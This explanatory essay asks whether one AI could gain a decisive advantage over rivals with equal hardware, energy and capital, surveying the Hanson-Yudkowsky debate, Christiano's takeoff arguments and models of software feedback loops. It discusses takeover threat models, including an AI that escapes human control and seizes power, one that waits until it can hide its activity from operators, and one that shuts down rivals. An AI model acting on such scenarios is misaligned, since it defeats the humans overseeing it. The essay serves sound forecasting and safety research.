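# Takeoff speed and resource parity: can one AI gain a decisive advantage over rivals with equal hardware, energy and capital?

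## What does it mean for competing AIs to have equal resources, and what is a takeoff?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who study the subject have long asked whether a single system could emerge from a takeoff in control of everyone else. That outcome is easier to picture if one system starts with a material advantage, such as more chips or a richer owner. A narrower question is whether one AI could still gain a decisive advantage over its competitors if none had more hardware, energy or capital than the others.

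Suppose two AI systems, A and B, run in identical data centres, with the same chips, power supply and budget, and differ only in that A forecasts better. Both are waiting for a hundred shipments of parts, of which twenty will arrive late. B knows only the average, so it gives every shipment a 20% chance of delay. A has worked out which suppliers are in trouble, so it gives twenty shipments an 80% chance and the other eighty a 5% chance. Both forecasts correctly imply twenty delays in total (for A, 16 plus 4). But if each system can afford spares for only twenty shipments, A will cover about sixteen of the delays, while B, choosing at random, will cover about four.

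Prediction here means assigning accurate probabilities to events, to the results of one's own actions and to a rival's moves. Late shipments are easier to predict than a rival's moves, because a ship doesn't change course when somebody forecasts its arrival, while B might well change its plans if it learned what A expected.

Ordering spare parts well would not be enough to make A dominant. A's advantage would have to extend far beyond shipping and earn it more money and machines than B can get. That advantage would also have to become overwhelming before B's owners copied A's methods or found another way to stop A.

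### Resources, capability and power

Resources are the chips, energy, money, machines and materials that a system can draw on, not its skill in using them. Compute is the amount of calculation available to train or run an AI system. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the cloud-computing era, as shorthand for computational resources. Money buys compute, so the two are partly interchangeable. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which builds an economic model of the transition to advanced AI, gives a rough exchange rate. A chip that rents for $1 an hour does about 10¹⁴ operations a second, and a standard estimate for the human brain is ten times that, so the equivalent of one brain costs something like $10 an hour. The chip is now old, and Davidson doubts how meaningful the brain figure is.

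Davidson also uses "effective compute", which combines compute with the quality of the algorithms, in his summary for Open Philanthropy, the funder that published the work. This measure doesn't suit a comparison of A and B. If they had equal effective compute, A's better methods would already be counted as a resource, leaving little to compare. Parity has to mean equal chips, with the software free to differ.

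Capability is how well a system performs tasks with a given amount of resources. Davidson measures it as the share of cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. He distinguishes this from the share of tasks AI could fully automate, which also depends on how many copies the available chips can run. For example, an AI that can do half of all cognitive work would replace almost nobody if the chips could run only one copy.

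Power is the ability to bring about outcomes that others oppose, and neither capability nor wealth guarantees it. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, imagines an AI program whose copies together outdo the rest of humanity but which might still have no strategic advantage, because different people control the copies and use them for different ends. She adds that new technologies usually turn out this way. In the discussion under the same post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano writes that an economically dominant firm seems more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to succeed in seizing everyone else's.

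A little algebra shows how equal capital can sit alongside unequal income. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two competing economies, a leader and a follower, for the research organisation RAND. The gap in income per head between them is

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

where each Δ is the difference between the leader's and the follower's logarithms. Here κ stands for capital per head, x for the quality of technology, z for how widely the economy has deployed AI, and α for capital's share of output. Equal capital means Δκ = 0, which leaves only technology and deployment. Set α at one third and suppose the leader's technology is twice as good, with deployment equal: its income is then 2^(2/3), or about 1.6 times, the follower's. If the leader's deployment gives it only half as much effective labour, the whole difference vanishes. The equation describes countries and carries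 over to two data centres only loosely, but it does separate having a better system from putting it to work.

### Equal to whom?

Resource parity means that competing AIs start with roughly equal resources. It doesn't require them to stay equal, because the question is whether one AI can gain more resources than its rivals, as it soon would if it profited from its forecasts.

Parity should also hold for each resource, not just in total value. Christiano pointed out that if one resource, such as the capacity to do AI research, abruptly became more important, the revaluation could raise a company's share of the world's resources from 0.01% to 90%. Two AIs with different holdings of equal value could become unequal in this way without either doing anything clever. If both have the same chips and the same cash, a jump in the price of chips enriches them equally.

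The effect of equal resources also depends on the number of rivals. With two AIs, even a slight advantage in productivity puts one ahead of all its competition. With ten, each AI has the same resources as any other, but only a ninth of what the other nine have together. If output is proportional to resources and those nine pool their efforts, the best AI must be nine times as productive as they are to match their combined output.

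One AI competing against the rest of the world is a different problem. In a guest contribution to Grace's post, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He later noted that even this would give it only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A commenter, diegocaleiro, thought the requirement too strong, because controlling a well-chosen part of the economy, such as armies, might be enough. Christiano's estimate does not directly apply to A and B, because it concerns a small project competing against the whole world.

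An AI could also beat B without being able to dominate the world. Bostrom calls the lead needed for that a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other respects "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The size of the lead needed depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry explains that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. Domination can also be much harder than destruction. For example, one reader of Grace's post suggested that the United States, with its first few atom bombs, may have been in a position to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a huge part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would not have collapsed over the loss of a few cities.

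Bostrom distinguishes having such an advantage from using it to form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the global level. Sytsma's "decisive economic advantage" is instead a process in which an early lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. In principle, this process could begin from a modest gap.

### How fast, and in what size of steps

According to the reading group instalment *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count days, weeks or months as fast and years or decades as slow, so a three-month takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale and fast on theirs. For a contest between AIs, "fast takeoff" is most useful if it means one too short for rivals and institutions to respond.

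What sets the speed, in Bostrom's model, is a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, most of the effort starts to come from the system itself. The reading group's notes give an example of this feedback. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as quickly, a gain too small to notice. If Google's products supported nearly everything its staff did, the same 10% would make them almost 10% more productive, and the feedback would become noticeable. With equal chips, A could therefore improve faster than B by directing its effort better or by working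 on methods with more room for improvement.

A takeoff is gradual if each system is only slightly better than systems that already exist, even if the whole change takes only a few years. An AI that improved by 10% every week would be about 140 times as good after a year, though no version would be more than 10% better than the one before it. A tenfold jump overnight after a decade of stagnation would be abrupt, even though it would come much later. The textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, treats continuity as a measure of surprise, which depends on whether progress follows a trend that people could have extrapolated, whatever its pace.

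Much confusion comes from writers who say "slow" when they mean gradual. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is that world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even this means growth of about 19% a year during the four-year doubling, compared with about 3% recently. Davidson generalises the test by taking the ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, weakly expects a gradual takeoff to take less time overall, because early AI would already be helping to build later AI, whereas in an abrupt takeoff that help arrives only near the end.

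The pace of improvement also determines how large a capability gap a given head start produces. A lead can be measured in time or as a ratio of capabilities, and the two are easy to confuse. If AI improves by 1% a week, a competitor four weeks ahead is about 4% better. At 10% a week, the same four-week lead makes it about 46% better.

All of this concerns what AI systems can do. Davidson distinguishes this "capabilities takeoff" from an "impact takeoff", the time between AI having a significant effect on the world and having a transformative one. He mostly measures capabilities takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His model's median for this was about three years. He measures impact takeoff as the time between world economic growth of 5% a year and growth of 20%.

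AI's capabilities and its effects on the world can take off at different speeds. Capabilities could jump suddenly while regulation, safety concerns or a shortage of physical equipment delayed the effects for decades. Or capabilities could build up over a long period while regulation kept AI almost entirely out of the economy, until a system that had escaped human control seized power and the effects arrived all at once. Researchers' forecasts suggest that the effects could lag far behind. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The wording of such questions can shift the answers by ten or fifteen years, which is too little to account for the 69-year gap.

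### From equal resources to a decisive advantage

For A to go from better forecasts to domination, three things have to happen:

1. Equal resources yield unequal capability.
2. Unequal capability yields more resources and more power.
3. The gap becomes decisive before rivals respond.

This resembles what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. In that argument, automated AI research gives one actor an insurmountable lead in AI, the lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, and the winner uses it to neutralise its opponents. The argument doesn't require the competitors to start out equal, though, and its final step is about using an advantage the winner already holds.

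Each step can fail while the other two hold. Equal chips would produce equal capability if A and B used the same published methods, or if both forecast about as well as the available data allow. A might forecast better but be able to do little with its forecasts, because the factories it needs take years to build or because its copies work for a thousand different customers. Or A might grow rich without gaining a decisive advantage, if B's owners buy or copy its software, the smaller competitors form an alliance, or a government takes control of the data centre.

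Each step can fail on its own, but the steps are related. If A's capability doubled every week, its rivals would have very little time to notice and respond, which would make the last step easier. But A would have just as little time to build anything, which would make the second step harder.

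## Why do people disagree about whether one AI could outrun equal rivals?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, an event they called "foom". Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky thought a single project could produce such an AI, while Hanson thought any one project would remain a small part of a much larger economy and depend on it for most of its progress.

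Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson assumed that the competitors had equal resources. But if Yudkowsky is right that better thinking can outweigh everyone else's resources, it could outweigh those of one rival with the same chips. If Hanson is right, A and B should stay close as long as they can buy from and copy each other.

### Improving the improver

Yudkowsky argues that writing, science and computers each made further invention easier, but the human brain that does the inventing has hardly changed since the first farmers. An AI able to rewrite its own code could improve the system that does the inventing. He compares ordinary progress to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at constant speed, so the distance covered grows linearly. If the wheelbarrow's speed were proportional to the distance already covered, that distance would grow exponentially.

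Self-improvement levels off if each gain leads to too little further gain. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky borrows k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor produces. For an AI, k is roughly how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If k is 0.5, one unit of improvement leads to another half, then a quarter, and the total never passes 2. At 0.9 the total approaches 10, and at 1 or above it grows without limit.

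The time each round takes also matters. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It took that long only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same k on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that can rewrite its software without waiting for new chip factories resembles the faster case, because each round of improvement takes less time.

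Yudkowsky describes what might happen at different values of k. If the returns to thinking grow only logarithmically, k is effectively below 1. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work gets back about 6.908 units, and reinvesting those raises the return to only 6.915. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. He attributes this view to Hanson but notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. If k is well above 1, the first AI to cross the threshold rapidly outgrows everything else.

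Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is human evolution. Natural selection didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains did not become exponentially harder to improve. He calls this summary "incredibly oversimplified". Human evolution is also weak evidence about the returns from a fixed stock of chips, because hominid brains were getting bigger as well as better.

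High returns wouldn't produce a single winner if every competitor enjoyed them, so it matters whether the leader's gains spread. Hominids pulled away from chimpanzees because their new genes never entered the chimpanzee population. China, by contrast, grew at about 8% a year while Australia grew at 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that other countries had already produced. Yudkowsky expects AI to resemble the hominid case if there are few leading projects, they keep their methods secret, and their systems differ so much that an improvement to one won't fit another. Then even a rival seven days behind might be too late, because the leader could use those seven days to develop overwhelming technology and shut the rival down.

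Yudkowsky describes an extreme case, which even he doesn't find plausible, in which a simple trick leads to superintelligence five seconds after somebody finds it. No competitor is likely to find the trick in the same five seconds, and the finder gains more by using it than by selling it. Large enough returns would therefore produce one winner almost regardless of the other conditions, and Yudkowsky leans towards a single winner mostly because he expects returns to be large. He concedes that open-source chess programs improved faster because their developers shared ideas, and says this made him take Hanson's alternative more seriously.

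### Thousands of small insights

Hanson asks readers to imagine investing in UberTool, a fictional company that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements to itself, and become able to dominate most industries. The closest real case he knows is the team led by computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few others had understood so early what computers could do, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubts that even a demonstration of modern software would have saved it, because useful tools need thousands of small insights that build up across a large community of makers and users.

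Yudkowsky's explanation is that too little of what Engelbart's team produced helped the team produce more. That may be true, but it leaves open how much more an AI's output would help the AI do so.

The gap between competitors with equal means depends heavily on how many separate insights progress requires. Suppose two AIs each independently have an even chance of finding any given improvement. If quality depends on 10,000 small improvements, each AI will find about 5,000, and their totals will typically differ by about 70, or a little over 1%. If it instead depends on one crucial idea, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them will have it.

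Hanson also listed the conditions that make the best competitor much better than the rest. The first is unequal resources, which parity rules out, but most of the others can still apply. Competitors diverge if winning once helps them win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. They stay closer together if information leaks, if they follow shared standards or if they buy from one another. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added other conditions, including how differently the competitors are built and how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. The two largely agreed about what could separate equal rivals but disagreed about which of these conditions AI would meet.

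In Hanson's reading of history, our form of life seems to have eliminated every alternative, but farming and industry had far less lopsided results, mainly because information about them leaked. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply, quotes a later statement in which he expects a transition of roughly ten years at some point in the next few centuries, after which the world economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He doesn't expect this growth to come from one innovation, because innovations are typically tiny compared with the world economy.

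### Christiano's slightly worse AI

Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. Before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, he reasons, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. It would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better AI would. The most powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that already contained AIs nearly as capable.

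This alone wouldn't keep rivals close. Each version of A could be only slightly better than the last while B was still twenty versions behind. Christiano gives an economic reason to expect a smaller gap. If somebody can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been profitable for somebody else to raise half as much, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits. If the advantage were military, the earlier investor could use it to take the later one's assets. Under resource parity, B can always afford to be the earlier investor.

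In an online chat between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano estimated that once AI's output is comparable to that of humans, AI will take about a year to become twice as impactful. He reasoned that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, so progress at that moment should be about as fast as it was just before. A rival six months behind would have about 71% of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but only about 1/8,000 of it if capability doubles every two weeks. Christiano also expected progress to speed up, with AI research perhaps doubling in speed after six months and again after three more, so a rival with a fixed delay would fall further and further behind in capability. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that even a gradual takeoff could give someone a decisive advantage.

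Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first, but he doesn't accept that it has nearly the same effect. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of human "brain tech", yet they haven't got 10% of the way to the Moon. No forerunner of Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas handled 10% as many transactions a year earlier. Feedback can make the jump sharper. In a nuclear reactor, k is the average number of fissions that each fission causes, so the reaction dies down when k is 0.999 and grows when it is 1.001. An AI that was mediocre at improving itself might therefore precede one that was great at it by only a month, or an hour.

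Other thresholds depend on the AI's surroundings. An AI that could hide only 95% of its activity would wait, because it would expect its operators to notice the rest, but it might act at once if it could hide everything. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time overall if most of the delay is bureaucratic. For reasons like these, Yudkowsky expects the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until a powerful AI suddenly ends it.

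Christiano argues that usefulness could jump between chimpanzees and humans because evolution wasn't selecting for it, so it came only as a by-product. AI developers, however, are trying to make useful systems, and he expects them to develop general ability as soon as they can. Yudkowsky replies that Christiano is explaining away an awkward example without giving a positive reason to expect smooth progress. He also thinks the example shows that a small change to a brain design can produce an enormous range of skills at once.

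Yudkowsky and Christiano also interpret the history of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, differently. Yudkowsky thinks a small amount of new technique broke the trend. Christiano, who admits that he doesn't know the details, suspects that progress in Go would look smooth if one allowed for the move from lone programmers to a large team at DeepMind. He thinks people will have invested trillions of dollars in advanced AI before it becomes decisive, leaving no neglected area for one company to exploit. Equal resources among rivals would have prevented DeepMind's leap if it came from spending more, but not if it came from a new idea.

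Yudkowsky's examples show that gradual progress in design can have sudden effects, though most fall far short of domination. He observes that no earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas has 10% of Amazon's market value, but Amazon still has competitors. Christiano doesn't rule out an abrupt change. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. In the chat, he called a fast takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

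### Whether being first is enough

Even if Yudkowsky is right that one AI will become superintelligent before the others, Wu (2022) argues in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, that this would not guarantee its dominance. Dominance depends on the gap between the leader and its rivals, and no particular level of intelligence guarantees a large one. An AI just short of superintelligence might be able to resist an AI just past it. The leader might run into diminishing returns while the others caught up, or might not know about rivals developing in secret. A wide gap also has to last, because taking over another AI's system takes time, which the target can use to find a defence.

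Wu's best point is that blocking a rival is easier than conquering it. To dominate, an AI has to turn a discovery into working technology and then defeat everyone else with it. The first step can take years. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb didn't explode until July 1945. A rival needs only enough of the same science to stop the attempt, and Wu thinks getting that usually takes less time.

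The example is less reassuring than it looks because those seven years reflect the pace of human research and construction, which people who expect a fast takeoff think AI will exceed. Wu offers no model or data to show that defence would stay quicker than attack, and argues only that lasting competition among several AIs is a real possibility. Wu's argument about energy use is weaker when the rivals are equal. By Wu's estimate, the 2016 version of AlphaGo drew more than 164,000 watts, while its human opponent used about 20. Such a handicap might slow an AI that was competing with people, but it would slow A and B equally.

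### A new kind of AI, and the limits of brains and chips

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes revived the case for a sudden takeoff. He expects a kind of AI quite different from today's large language models. It would keep learning as it works and need so little computing that a single chip might support the equivalent of one human. He thinks that once this kind of AI does anything impressive, it will take very little extra work to reach superintelligence, which could therefore emerge into a world much like today's. He acknowledges that most of his colleagues find the scenario extraordinarily unlikely or think events have already refuted it.

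If Byrnes is right, hardware would hardly affect who gets ahead. If A and B each had 100,000 chips and only A had the recipe, A could run the equivalent of 100,000 people and B couldn't run any. But B could run just as many as soon as it learned the recipe, so A's lead would depend on how long it could keep the secret and how much it could do in the meantime. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, disagrees for reasons close to Christiano's. He thinks a weaker, less efficient version would come first, perhaps in combination with language models. He expects someone with a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer's graphics chip.

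Jacob Cannell, an engineer, doubts that such sudden gains in efficiency are available at all. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he measures intelligence by the statistical link between an agent's possible actions and the future states of the world it can observe. An agent can make that link strong only by predicting what its actions will lead to, which takes computing power. If I stands for this measure of intelligence, then roughly

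I = min(I/flop × flop/J × J, I/flop × flop/$ × $)

where a flop is one arithmetic operation, J is energy in joules and $ is money. Whichever runs out first, energy or money, sets the limit. A and B have the same energy and money, and their identical chips perform the same number of operations per joule and per dollar. Only I/flop, the efficiency of their software, can differ.

Cannell was responding to Yudkowsky's claim that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell estimates that the brain performs perhaps 10¹⁴ operations a second on 10 watts. Using a million times less energy would leave about one electronvolt per operation, which he thinks is too little for reliable conventional computing. Reversible computers, which avoid the energy loss from erasing information, might need less, but he expects them to be larger, more expensive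 or less reliable.

He also thinks a sudden leap in software is unlikely. Evolution searched for hundreds of millions of years and found similar solutions in several separate lineages, and human researchers have since arrived at the same one, neural networks that approximate Bayesian inference. Even AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, needed 5,000 specialised chips and far more games of Go than any human expert plays in a lifetime. This is decent evidence that neural networks are a good basic design, but weaker evidence that nobody will find a much more efficient way to train them.

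Cannell also estimated how quickly an AI could retrain itself. At the time, the world had fewer than a million suitable high-end chips, which together could perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. If a human-level AI takes 10²⁶ operations to train and the next level takes ten times as many, an AI that seized all those chips would need ten days to move up one level. If human level took only 10²⁴ operations, Cannell thought the AI might move up three levels in a week. More chips would shorten these times, but an AI with only a tenth of the world's supply would take ten times as long.

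These limits are evidence against an AI overtaking all of civilisation within days. They are much less of an obstacle to A, which doesn't need a millionfold improvement to beat one rival with identical chips. Software ten times as efficient as B's would give A the same advantage as ten times the hardware.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how much better software can get on a fixed stock of chips. Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect enormous gains, possibly within days or weeks, while Cannell expects sudden gains to be modest. Christiano would not be surprised if the total gains were enormous, but he expects them to arrive in steps that other developers can match. Economists and AI researchers have modeled the feedback loop in which AI improves AI software on existing chips, to estimate whether each gain makes the next one easier or harder to find.

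A large gain gives A an advantage only while B lacks it, so the disagreement also depends on how well insights spread. Hanson expects AI developers to trade and copy improvements much as firms do now. Yudkowsky thinks that very different designs and deliberate secrecy could prevent this. A method that could make A dominant would give A a strong reason to hide it, but it would also give B a strong reason to steal it.

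It is even harder to judge how far foresight can substitute for physical resources. In a scenario Yudkowsky sketched in 2013, an AI learns to predict the structures of proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that can deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. If its predictions were good enough, A would need few experiments and little equipment, and B's equal share of machines would do little to protect it. Yudkowsky noted in 2021 that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had become good enough at predicting protein structures to start replacing other methods, but no molecular factories have followed. Predicting the shape of a protein is only part of predicting how a machine made of proteins would work. One of Byrnes's critics thinks that even a superintelligence would need a year or more of real-world experiments before it could do without human supply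 chains. Yudkowsky distrusts any such limit, because a smarter mind may find possibilities that nobody has considered. He also concedes that this argument seems impossible to defeat, which makes it a poor guide to what an AI could do.

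## Can one AI pull ahead using the same chips as its rivals?

If A finds a way to run an AI researcher on half the compute, its data centre can run twice as many, and all of them can look for the next saving. A could use this software feedback loop to pull ahead of B without buying anything. How far ahead it gets depends partly on whether successive improvements come faster or slower.

### When each doubling comes faster

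Economists usually describe the loop with a model of invention that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let S stand for software efficiency, the amount of useful work that a given amount of compute can do, and R for research effort. Then

rate of improvement in S = δ × R^λ × S^(1 − β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to research effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, every doubling of software efficiency halves the percentage gain that the same research effort produces. AI developers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from their training data, and they can't make the same discovery twice.

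If AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, research effort grows in proportion to S. Putting S in place of R gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − β)

Whether progress speeds up therefore depends on the ratio r = λ/β. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems and growth accelerates, while if r is below 1, growth fades. For example, if β = 1 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months, then at r = 1.2 each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, so the next two take 10.4 and 9.1 months. At r = 0.8 each takes about 1.15 times as long, so the next two take 13.8 and 15.8 months.

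The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how sharply. Economists generally assume that λ is at most 1, in which case an r of 1.2 requires β to be at most about 0.83. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates more gently.

A can pull ahead even if r is 1 or less. Suppose A is better at choosing research projects, so that at any given level of software it progresses 20% faster than B. Suppose also that B's first doubling takes a year and neither learns from the other. With β = 1, after three years A's software will be about 1.35 times as efficient as B's if r is 0.8, about 1.5 times if r is 1, and about twice as efficient if r is 1.2. The gap grows with r because the loop enlarges A's initial advantage more when r is higher.

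### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate the ratio r directly, without estimating λ and β separately. If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates over some period, the benefit of the extra effort must just offset the increasing difficulty, and r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took this approach in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. They compared how quickly efficiency had doubled in several areas of software with how quickly research inputs had grown, and estimated that r was between 1 and 4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their range alongside earlier and later estimates, including those by Ege Erdil and colleagues for computer chess (2024), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for several fields of AI (2025), and by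 Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

| What improved | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
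| Language models, chiefly the compute needed to run them | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges in the table excludes values below 1. Tadepalli's figure is only slightly above 1, because he estimates that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year while staff numbers at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. He focuses on inference (running trained models) because the compute it requires determines how many AI researchers a data centre can run. His most direct evidence is the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. That evidence alone would give an r of about 1.36, but it comes from a small set of models over a short period, so he averages it with three estimates based on training.

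Even if r is above 1, the acceleration may take a long time to matter. At r = 1.07 and β = 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 5% less time than the last. Software would have to become roughly 20,000 times as efficient before the doubling time halved.

The estimates also depend heavily on which measure of efficiency the researcher chooses. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures for how quickly the compute needed for a given result has fallen. One estimate for large models is a factor of 2.5 a year, a common estimate is 3, and a recent one that counts every stage of development is 10. If research inputs tripled each year, these would imply values of r of about 0.8, 1 and 2.1, so anyone confident that r is above or below 1 is relying on their choice of measure.

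### The tasks AI can't do

The simple loop assumes that AI does all the research. Tadepalli models the period when people still do some of it. In his model, research consists of many tasks, none of which can fully replace another. AI software can improve by doing its existing tasks with less compute, or by learning to do tasks that only people could do before. He finds that acceleration lasts only if both kinds of improvement are fast enough.

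Suppose AI could write code at no cost, but people still had to choose every project. Progress would soon depend almost entirely on how quickly they chose. Now suppose that AI learned to do every task but became no cheaper to run. The same number of AI researchers would have to spread themselves over more tasks, and their total output would stop growing.

Tadepalli estimates how fast AI is taking over new tasks using measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of tasks that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software. He then uses the lengths of the tasks in METR's test set to calculate that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that remained for humans. The resulting speed is more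 than three times what acceleration requires, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true speed could be too slow.

The calculation assumes that only a task's length makes it hard for AI. People could remain a bottleneck for longer than METR's trend suggests if some short tasks, such as deciding which result to trust, stay difficult.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence. Both kinds of improvement were fast enough in 49% of them. He says this figure reflects how he chose the ranges, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The outcome depended most on efficiency growth. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth accelerated, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Better data on efficiency would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than better data on all the other inputs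 combined.

### The need for experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out an important use of chips, which is testing AI researchers' ideas. Doubling the number of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips doesn't double the number of experiments they can run, so most of them might be left waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between thought and experiments, a number that says how easily one can replace the other. Suppose both inputs have equal weight and start at 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, research output is

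2 × thought × experiments / (thought + experiments)

A hundredfold increase in thought then raises output from 1 to 1.98, and even unlimited thought can't raise it above 2. At an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of the product of thought and experiments, so a hundredfold increase in thought multiplies output by ten. At an elasticity of 2, the same increase multiplies output by about thirty.

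Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. If companies respond to such a change by using much more compute per employee, that suggests compute can replace labour. With this approach they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would leave plenty of room for the software feedback loop.

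Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need to test ideas on models almost as large as the best ones. Such experiments have become more expensive, because the best models have grown faster than compute has become cheaper. When they counted experiments relative to the size of the latest models, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thought is useless without extra experiments. In that case, the loop could keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since a fixed team of humans could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

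The available data don't show which of the two estimates is right. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate, by Josh You of the research institute Epoch AI, that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs 10%. The size of the ratio of research compute to training compute wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that a changing ratio could make the second estimate badly wrong, because they in effect assume that the number of large experiments never changed.

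More careful thinking could also replace some experiments. Researchers can discard bad ideas before testing them, design tests that answer several questions at once, or learn from small models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed. The limited data suggest that a software explosion would be impossible if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they do. They might have to if small experiments reveal little about what works at the largest scale.

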